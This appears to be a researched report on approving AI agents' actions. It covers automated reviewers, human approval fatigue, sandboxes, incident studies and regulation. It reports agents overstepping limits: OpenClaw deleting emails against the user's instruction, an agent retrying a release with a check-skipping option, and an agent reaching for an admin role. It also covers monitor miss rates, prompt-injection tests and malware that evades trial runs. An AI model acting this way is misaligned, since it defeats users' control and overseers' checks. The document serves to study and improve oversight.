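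Real reviewers may not move their cut-off that far. The radiologists in the mammography experiment moved theirs by much less than the ideal amount when cancer became rarer. A reviewer who kept the old cut-off after the allowlist was introduced would stop only 44% of the harm.

The formula also counts every harmful action equally. If an allowlist exempts mostly edits that the user can undo, even a large number of harmful actions may do little damage. Anthropic's argument for the second tier depends on this. A fairer comparison would weight each action by the damage it does, but that requires estimating the damage for each one.

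### A test of Claude Code's coverage

One published test supplies both numbers for the formula. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark for auto mode made up of 128 instructions in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are not, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs. The tasks were to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, restart services and remove old stored files. Fixed criteria (the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system) determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

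The researchers ran the tasks in isolated containers with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item the instruction did not cover. The automated reviewer never received 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits to files inside the project, which belong to the second tier.

The table follows the unauthorised actions. Its shares come from Ji and colleagues' counts.

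| Task | Unauthorised actions | Reached the automated reviewer | Blocked, as a share of those | Blocked, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stored files | 84 | 35 (42%) | 17% | 7% |
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 30 (94%) | 50% | 47% |
| Delete branches | 22 | 22 (100%) | 23% | 23% |
| Restart services | 4 | 4 (100%) | 25% | 25% |
| All tasks | 142 | 91 (64%) | 30% | 19% |

Coverage was worst where the project folder contained a file that recorded the stored items. The agent often couldn't find the command it expected, so it edited that file instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the most natural tool available, not trying to evade the check. Edits are exempt on the assumption that a bad one is easy to review and undo, which is less true when the file controls a running system.

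In this test, exempting project edits from review separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as exempting actions at random would have. Of the 93 exempt edits, 55% were unauthorised, compared with 57% of the 160 actions that went to the reviewer.

Even so, the larger problem was that the reviewer missed most of the unauthorised actions it received. If it had also checked the edits and caught unauthorised ones at the same 30% rate, it would have blocked about 42 unauthorised actions instead of 27. It would probably have blocked some legitimate edits as well, since it wrongly stopped 32% of the authorised actions that reached it. With the exemption unchanged, a reviewer that caught every unauthorised action it received would have blocked 91.

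Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks without touching anything it shouldn't, compared with 29.7% when the same model ran with no permission check.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use. More than half of the attempted actions were unauthorised, because Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side and made many instructions vague. They also put the record files inside the project folder, which isn't where every real project keeps them. The automated reviewer had a much lower miss rate in Anthropic's own tests on employees' real sessions. A Claude model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic changed some of the exemptions and released newer models.

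### Rules about consequences

A rule could refer to what an action does, such as spending money or deleting something, instead of the text of a command. The standing rules in Yan's user study worked this way, but the researcher had categorized each scripted action beforehand. A real agent needs software to categorize actions that involve tools it has never used.

Yan built and tested such software separately. A Claude model reads a tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then labels the kinds of action the tool can perform. The software stores these labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, it applies the strictest. If no rule matches or the model is unsure, the user receives an approval request.

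Yan compared the model's labels for 120 tools with labels that three people had assigned by hand. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model identified the main action for 90%, but the complete set of actions for only 69%. On all 120 tools, the model identified the complete set for 73%, compared with 43% for simple keyword matching.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When doubtful cases went to the user, the share missed fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a request to the user.

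If an agent used all its tools equally often, and the mislabelled ones ran freely, a "never" rule would stop 86% of the actions the user wanted to forbid. An "ask" rule would stop fewer, because the user can still approve them. In Yan's study, people with standing rules refused a third of the overreach they saw. At that rate, an "ask" rule would stop about 29% of the actions the user wanted to forbid.

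Those figures come from a hard set of tools, since Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels between runs, while ten clear-cut tools received the same labels every time. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, so a dishonest tool maker could produce worse results. Yan concludes that the software is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

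Labelling tools brings a rule closer to an action's effect, but the rule still doesn't account for context. The model labels each tool once, based on what the tool can generally do, and does not examine individual calls. A tool that can delete files therefore gets the same label whether the agent uses it on a temporary file or on the only copy of a contract.

### Review after the fact at AI companies

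Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) give a much smaller figure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents inside leading AI companies. The estimate covers dedicated safety review after an agent has acted, so it does not mean that 99.99% of actions skip an approval request. It also covers only companies' internal agents, not those that customers use.

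Pistillo and colleagues used voluntary reports from two companies to infer how much agent activity people review. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic reported that its monitoring models flag about 100,000 session records a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people examine about 50 of those. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and neither company's figures include engineers who check an agent's work as part of their own jobs.

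Such a small share could still be adequate if the monitors always placed the most harmful sessions among the 50, because people would then see the worst cases every week. They would see almost none of those cases if the 50 were a random sample. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated the steps that summarise the flagged records or the human review that follows, so it is unknown how many of the harmful sessions people see.

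Review after the fact can also come too late to prevent harm. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An approval request would have held up the action, if the action had been one that required approval.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant known flaws throughout their agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The result would reflect both how much of the work is checked and how well the checks detect flaws, because it would include flaws in work that nobody was due to review.

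## Incident reports and responsibility for approved actions

Users may complain in public when neither an approval request nor a later review stops a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run every action without asking.) The reports show how approval fails in real work, but not how often.

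### How the researchers sorted the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers took 205 reports from GitHub issues, where users publicly report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a national database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

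| Category | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 158 | Someone confirmed harm |
| Exploit | 49 | Someone demonstrated a way to attack |
| Weakness | 83 | A flaw exists, but nobody has demonstrated its effect |

Of the 290 reports, 132 don't describe an accident. The researchers read 100 reports closely to define their labels for causes and effects. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so the smaller counts are approximate.

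One report can have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, usually by doing something the user didn't intend. The surrounding software, which carries out the model's actions and applies the permission rules, contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the action would do. At least six reports involved both, since the two counts add up to 111.

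The scheme has no label for a person who could have understood a request but approved it unread, perhaps because people rarely admit this when complaining about a product. The 105 reports are therefore better evidence about automatic approval and opaque requests than about approval fatigue, although the researchers blame fatigue for much of the automatic approval.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

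The number of incidents that reach the public depends on three things:

reported incidents = agent actions × share that do harm × share of the harm that someone reports.

Users reported 158 confirmed incidents over two years, but nobody has counted the actions that agents took in that time. The total number of incidents depends on how often users report them. It would be 1,580 if they report one in ten, and about 1.6 million if they report one in 10,000.

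Some kinds of harm are also much more likely to be reported. The user noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that include when they noticed, but harm that nobody notices rarely gets reported. In the 8% where the affected user never found out, security researchers made the report. Of the reports that mention recovery, 40% describe a loss that was at least partly permanent. That share is probably lower among all incidents, because a developer who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it.

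Incident reports also leave out the harmful commands that reviewers stopped, since those caused no accident. The figure of 105 out of 290 is therefore not the share of harmful commands that reviewers miss.

The incident reports can't show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports. In Anthropic's usage records, roughly 20% to 40% of sessions were fully automatic, depending on the user's experience, so automatic approval may be about as common in the reports as in ordinary use. Comparing the danger would require incident counts and session counts for both settings.

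Human reviewers would not have prevented all 80 cases with automatic approval. If each case involved one harmful action and a person had been asked to approve it, reviewers who caught harm as often as the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, about 14% of the time, would have stopped about 11 of them. At the 60% rate that Yan measured under per-action approval, they would have stopped 48.

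### An instruction that nothing enforced

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to archive old email. In posts quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she said she had asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to".

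Yue never received an approval request. Her screenshots, described in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, show the agent announcing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She told it not to, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

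Yue blamed compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Her large inbox triggered this step, and she said the agent lost her instruction as a result. She admitted that she had become overconfident after the same routine worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox may never have filled enough of the agent's memory to trigger compaction.

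The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, attributes the deletion to the agent "ignoring" a safety rule. The 290-report study treats ignored instructions (38 reports) and instructions lost in compaction (28) as separate causes. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that the software had removed.

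The agent's own account doesn't show whether it still had Yue's instruction to wait for approval when it acted. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer either way.

Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that such a file survives compaction, so the rule is harder to lose. But it is still an instruction rather than an enforced boundary, which would have blocked every deletion until Yue answered. Yan uses the incident to illustrate this distinction.

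Yue had no approval request to refuse, so she could only interrupt the agent, and her first attempts failed. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. She had worded her orders differently, so she may have had a working way to stop the agent without knowing how to use it.

### Requests that never appeared

One Cursor user in the 290-report study turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had approved removing the protection but not the deletions that followed.

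Anthropic's incident log describes a similar mismatch between a user's instruction and an agent's action. The user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer cluster. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had never named that job, and it could have belonged to a colleague.

In another case from the log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Approval of the first command would not have covered the second, but a standing permission for every command that starts the same way could have covered both.

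Anthropic adapted these cases to illustrate what its automated reviewer should block. It doesn't say which permission mode was on, whether a person approved the action or, in the case involving the job, whether anyone lost work. The cases show how agents overreach, but without those details readers can't tell whether a human reviewer failed.

Incident reports show how hard it can be to decide what a user has authorised. Anthropic examined harmful actions that its automated reviewer had let through. In most cases, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. An employer investigating an accident must also decide what an earlier approval covered.

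### Requests that a user approved

The study of 290 reports gives an example in which a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval request shows a shell script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and searches the file for both the old and new words. The user chooses "yes" and tells Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly.

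The replacement goes as planned, but the user had to read a dense script to approve a one-word change and has given standing permission for a command that can rewrite other files.

Short requests can be just as uninformative. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code is in `setup.py` to run, but the request shows only the file's name. If the script stole passwords, the log would contain a valid approval from a user who couldn't have known from the request what the script would do. The researchers propose a filesystem that would show the effects instead of the command.

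The three kinds of failure leave different evidence and point to different people.

| What went wrong | What an investigator would find | Who was in a position to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A user approved a harmful request | The approval and the text of the request | The user, if the request showed the effect; otherwise mainly the agent's maker |
| No request appeared | A rule, mode or default that exempted the action | Whoever created the exemption: the user, the employer or the maker |
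| Nothing enforced the user's instruction | An instruction in the chat and an action that contradicts it | The maker, by providing an enforced setting; the user, by choosing it where it exists |

### The moral crumple zone

There is reason to be cautious about blaming the person who approved a harmful action, even though they are the obvious choice. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Madeleine Clare Elish, an academic who studies automation, argued that a person in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the moral and legal blame when the whole system malfunctions. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

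The column adds that such blame can be unfair because AI systems can work faster than people can realistically control, and because people tend to trust machines even after a warning. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. If a company blames only the last person who could have intervened, it may also leave the design that caused the accident unchanged.

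This argument fits the user who approved `python3 setup.py` very well, but it fits less well when the request is clear, as it was for the people in Yan's experiment who approved a permanent deletion. How much blame a reviewer deserves should therefore depend on what the request showed, how many other requests came with it, and whether the reviewer was free to refuse. An approval log normally establishes only the first of these.

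People usually defend human approval by saying that somebody has to answer for the action, and an agent can't. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that a bank may need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. He adds that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

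A named approver may also be more careful, because they could be blamed for a miss. But this doesn't give them any more information about the request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a short description had a *d'* of about 1.3. To catch 90% of harmful requests at that level, a reviewer would have to refuse about half of the harmless ones. Even with the most informative display, they would have to refuse about 30%. Few employers would accept that many refusals, so the reviewer would face pressure to approve requests while still being blamed for misses.

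People can be accountable for an agent's actions without approving each one. The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) reports a speech in which Menon, Singapore's former central bank chief, compared using agents to a family office hiring an outside investment manager. The office sets limits beforehand rather than approving every trade. Menon thinks users can delegate the execution of a task to an agent, but not ownership of the outcome.

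On that view, whoever decided what an agent could do without approval should often answer for its actions. That person could take an afternoon to test the rules and consult a colleague, whereas someone reviewing the fortieth request of the day has a few seconds. This approach works only if the organisation records who made each exemption and lets that person change it.

Companies may prefer a named approver because it is simple to arrange. The Straits Times column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule shows who approved a change, but it gives protection only if the senior engineers have time to read the changes. That time can be expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

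### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
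- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The Act calls for awareness of automation bias, which it describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. This is a weak requirement, because people often trust machines even after being warned not to. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

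The legal term "high-risk" covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally qualify. A coding agent doesn't qualify merely because it can delete a database, so Article 14 wouldn't normally apply to a Claude Code approval request or to Yue's inbox.

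The duties are also not yet in force. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require a test with planted errors. The maker does have to document its oversight measures, and such a test would be good evidence that they work. The article's most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them missed 80% of false matches independently, both would miss 64%, so adding a second reviewer doesn't remove the need to check how well the first one performs.

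### Singapore's rules for finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has issued two documents, one on AI agents and one on AI in general. The first is a white paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), written with banks and technology firms. Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) reprints MAS's 3 July announcement, which describes SAFR as an industry-developed framework.

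SAFR concerns agents that can take actions such as making payments, placing trades or approving loans. According to Fintech News Singapore, it sets out how an institution can authorise those actions, send some to a person and record the decision before the agent acts. But the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so banks don't have to follow it.

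MAS's general guidelines on managing AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, carry more weight because they set out supervisory expectations. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, which according to Digital Policy Alert includes agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists human oversight, testing and monitoring among the expected controls. The expectations on governance and risk assessment take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls a year later.

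MAS guidelines hold a financial institution accountable for AI in the services it delivers, even if another company built or operates it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. A bank therefore can't pass responsibility to the agent's maker. It could still blame the employee who approved the action, although the guidelines also make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks.

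The draft guidelines addressed the problem of repeated approvals more directly than Article 14. According to Mondaq, under the proposed text human oversight should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should document interventions. A record of interventions shows that reviewers sometimes refuse payments but, like an approval rate, it doesn't show how many harmful ones they approve.

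Accounts of the draft and final guidelines don't mention a duty to measure what reviewers miss. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance about agents, which could add one. The evidence Pan says banks need would be a reasonable start: where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes the proposed action, and where it only causes delay.

Responsibility is less settled when the agent belongs to a customer. In a speech on 19 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun asked who bears responsibility if an agent goes beyond its instructions. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent can't tell whether the customer authorised it. MAS is developing a protocol that would let the bank see whom the agent represents and what it may do. The bank could then refuse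 a payment outside those limits even if the customer never received an approval request.

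## Redesigned approval and how it has been tested

Employers and agent makers can redesign the approval check by handing most decisions to a model, restricting what the agent can reach so that it asks less often, showing reviewers what a command does, or trying to keep reviewers alert. The largest published tests are of review by a model, and most of them come from companies that sell it.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

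In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks most actions that aren't exempt from review, in up to two steps. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately. If an action is flagged, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only flagged actions get this second check because it takes more compute.

In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, and the automated reviewer blocked it because the role gave far more access than the user had requested.

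Anthropic compared a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions with versions that see more or less. Adding the agent's commentary and the results of its actions made the reviewer worse at catching overreach, but without the results it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up. When the reviewer saw only the actions, it missed the least harm but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

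The reviewer requires specific consent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) doesn't lift a block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. The reviewer also applies limits the user states, such as "don't push", but compaction of the conversation can remove them. Summer Yue believed this had happened to her instruction about her inbox.

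Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick and slow checks together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harm through. The 17% figure is 9 of the 52 actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

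In the example of 1,000 requests with 5 harmful ones, the quick check would flag about 85 harmless actions. The slow check would reduce that to 4. The reviewer would still block about four of the five harmful requests, so roughly half of all blocks would be correct. In signal detection terms, the two checks together have a *d'* of about 3.6 and a cut-off of 0.85, compared with 2.9 and −0.07 for the quick check alone. The slow check makes the reviewer better at telling harmful from harmless actions, but also more lenient.

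These error rates come from Anthropic employees and an older version of the reviewer that ran on Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has different rules, so its current error rates could be higher or lower.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after twenty blocks. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing harmful would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach that number, so a return to the user should mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the reviewer lacks information. Anthropic says the usual reason is missing information about the user's systems. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action.

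### Comparisons with human reviewers

Anthropic's planted-command test compared auto mode, the automated reviewer, with human testers on the same commands. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

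These commands were plainly dangerous. There is no comparable human miss rate for real overreach, of which the automated reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic collected the 52 overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The share that employees refused would overstate how well people catch overreach, because a refusal was one way for an action to enter the set and harm that nobody noticed was left out.

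Showing the 52 actions to new reviewers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they would know less than the original users about what the task was for, and that knowledge is the main reason to ask a user. A fair test would have to send a random half of an agent's risky actions to its user and the other half to the model. Someone would then need to determine which of the actions the user had wanted.

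Anthropic also compared manual and automatic sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones.

Those are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an average session. For instance, if monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and the order would reverse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on more fragile systems.

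Two outside companies attacked the reviewer on Anthropic's behalf. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo built its attacks to be hard, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

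Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the automated reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The effect was clearer in Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review. The reviewer may not account for the whole drop, because the two Codex settings also differ in what the agent can access. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

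### Automated review as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March. It first became a default less than five months later. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is now also the default in the VS Code editor, but Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law and for programs that run it with no user present. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

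The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A user who keeps the default has to remember to add a rule or switch modes before such a change.

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review. The agent acts freely inside a sandbox. According to OpenAI, review begins when the agent requests wider permissions, tries to reach a blocked network address, edits a file outside the permitted folders or opens a new website. A separate Codex agent then considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the sandbox boundary as an obstacle.

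OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the feature should block: sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and destructive actions with a serious risk of permanent damage. Anthropic's list is similar. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that the automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it receives. Like a person's approval rate, the 99% figure doesn't show how much harm the reviewer misses.

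### Fewer requests through sandboxes

OpenAI's 200-fold reduction comes from the sandbox and the automated reviewer together, so it doesn't show how many requests a sandbox removes on its own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers a rougher comparison, testing YoloFS, a new filesystem for agents, against existing products. The test used 112 small tasks, each involving one file operation, such as copying or deleting. A script answered the approval requests and chose "don't ask again" whenever that option was available.

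| Agent | Requests per task inside the project | Requests per task outside the project | Average over all 112 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with its sandbox | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code, older version | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Copilot | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Codex never requested approval for work inside the project, because the sandbox limited what it could do there. Outside the project, it requested approval nearly as often as Claude Code did. A sandbox therefore prevents the most requests when the task stays inside the project. The products differ in other ways too. Users who choose "don't ask again" less often than the script did would see more requests from all of them.

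When a sandbox stops a command, the software often offers to run it again without the sandbox. In another test, researchers gave the agents 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Codex's sandbox stopped the command, so Codex asked to run it outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but none of the damage it would cause, and presented approval as the way to complete the task.

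Of the 290 incident reports, 41 involved a sandbox poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or program builds, and repeated offers to leave the sandbox led users to switch it off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent with permission to change a project can still delete it.

Most of the requests that sandboxes remove are harmless, so a larger share of the remaining requests should be harmful. That would help only if users then reviewed them more closely. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer requests refused no more of the overreaching ones. Neither OpenAI's figures nor the file tests include how often people missed harmful requests.

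### Showing effects before they become final

No reviewer can judge some commands from their text alone. `make clean && make` is meant to clear out old build files and rebuild the project, but the actual instructions are in a separate file called a Makefile. "Clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and the approval request would look the same.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called CAPER that runs the command before deciding on it. (This team is separate from the two other Wu teams, who studied data sharing and developers' habits.) CAPER works in four steps:

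1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there with no network access and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recorded activity into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files.
4. A model compares the report with the user's task. If it allows the command, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

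In one test, a user asked the agent to run a database migration, which changes how a database is organised. The agent's command also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

To measure the value of the report, the team built 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. With no approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The table shows how well one model reviewed the tasks when given different information.

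| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model could not observe the effects, it prevented harm mainly by refusing most actions. The prediction made it safer still, but no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Observing the effects made it better at this, and a reviewer needs that improvement in *d'* when harm is rare.

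A weaker model benefited less from the same report. Its false alarms fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm went from 25.5% to 33.3%, a rise small enough to be chance. If a tired person responds the same way, better requests would spare users some needless refusals without preventing more harm.

The strong model did best when it saw only the command and its effects, with harm falling to 1.0% and no false alarms. This may be because a conversation contains things that look like consent, which also misled Anthropic's reviewer.

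CAPER's advantage was smaller when the harm wasn't hidden in a tool. On SABER, a separate set of 682 risky coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 19.7% without approval and between 14.8% and 21.2% with six other systems. But the agent safely completed fewer of the tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%). The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report.

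Claude Code's auto mode, one of the six systems, had a harm rate of 14.8% on SABER and 62.7% on the hidden-harm tasks. But Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so those figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells.

Trial runs also have limits. CAPER can restore files but can't take back a message that has left the machine, so it has to block the network during the trial. A malicious program could detect the trial and delay any harmful action until afterward, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

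#### Holding changes back

YoloFS, the filesystem from the incident study, lets the agent work on a provisional version of the user's files. After every command, the agent sees a list of what changed and can return to an earlier state. The real files stay unchanged until the user reviews the remaining changes at the end and approves them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so by default YoloFS pauses when a program tries to open a file in the user's home folder and asks the user about that file. If a harmless-looking build command tries to read the user's login key, the request names the key. The user can allow or refuse the access once, or set a rule that applies to future attempts by any command. The agent can't change these rules or approve its own requests.

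Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the harm in 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden damage. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, it accepted a deployment script's deletion of the original source code after the script had copied it to a new folder. YoloFS still held these changes back, but a user would have had to spot them in the final review.

CAPER's developers tested YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks with a different agent. The agent reversed changes in 66 of them. Of the 36 tasks where it never did, 33 ended in harm. That result doesn't include the protection a careful user might add at the end. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no approval, partly because a password leak can't be undone.

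The tests of CAPER and YoloFS used only models and scripts, so they can't show whether people make better decisions with this information. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests they might, since volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more of the facts. But those volunteers reviewed requests one at a time. With YoloFS, users do one large review at the end, when the task appears finished and they may be keen to accept the result. A test with people could plant one harmful deletion among 5 changed files for some users and among 200 for others.

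### Keeping reviewers attentive

Better descriptions won't help reviewers who have stopped reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, they would also answer a question, such as what assumption their approval rests on. This should make it harder to approve by reflex and reduce anchoring.

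A tool could hide the agent's description of a command and ask the user to type what the command will change. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 such answers would take more than four hours, while 50 would take less than 13 minutes, so the method is practical only for a small share of actions, which somebody has to choose well. Users may also learn to type "looks fine" every time. The paper bases its case for these measures on earlier research and doesn't test them on agent approvals. It also cites early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

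#### Varied warnings

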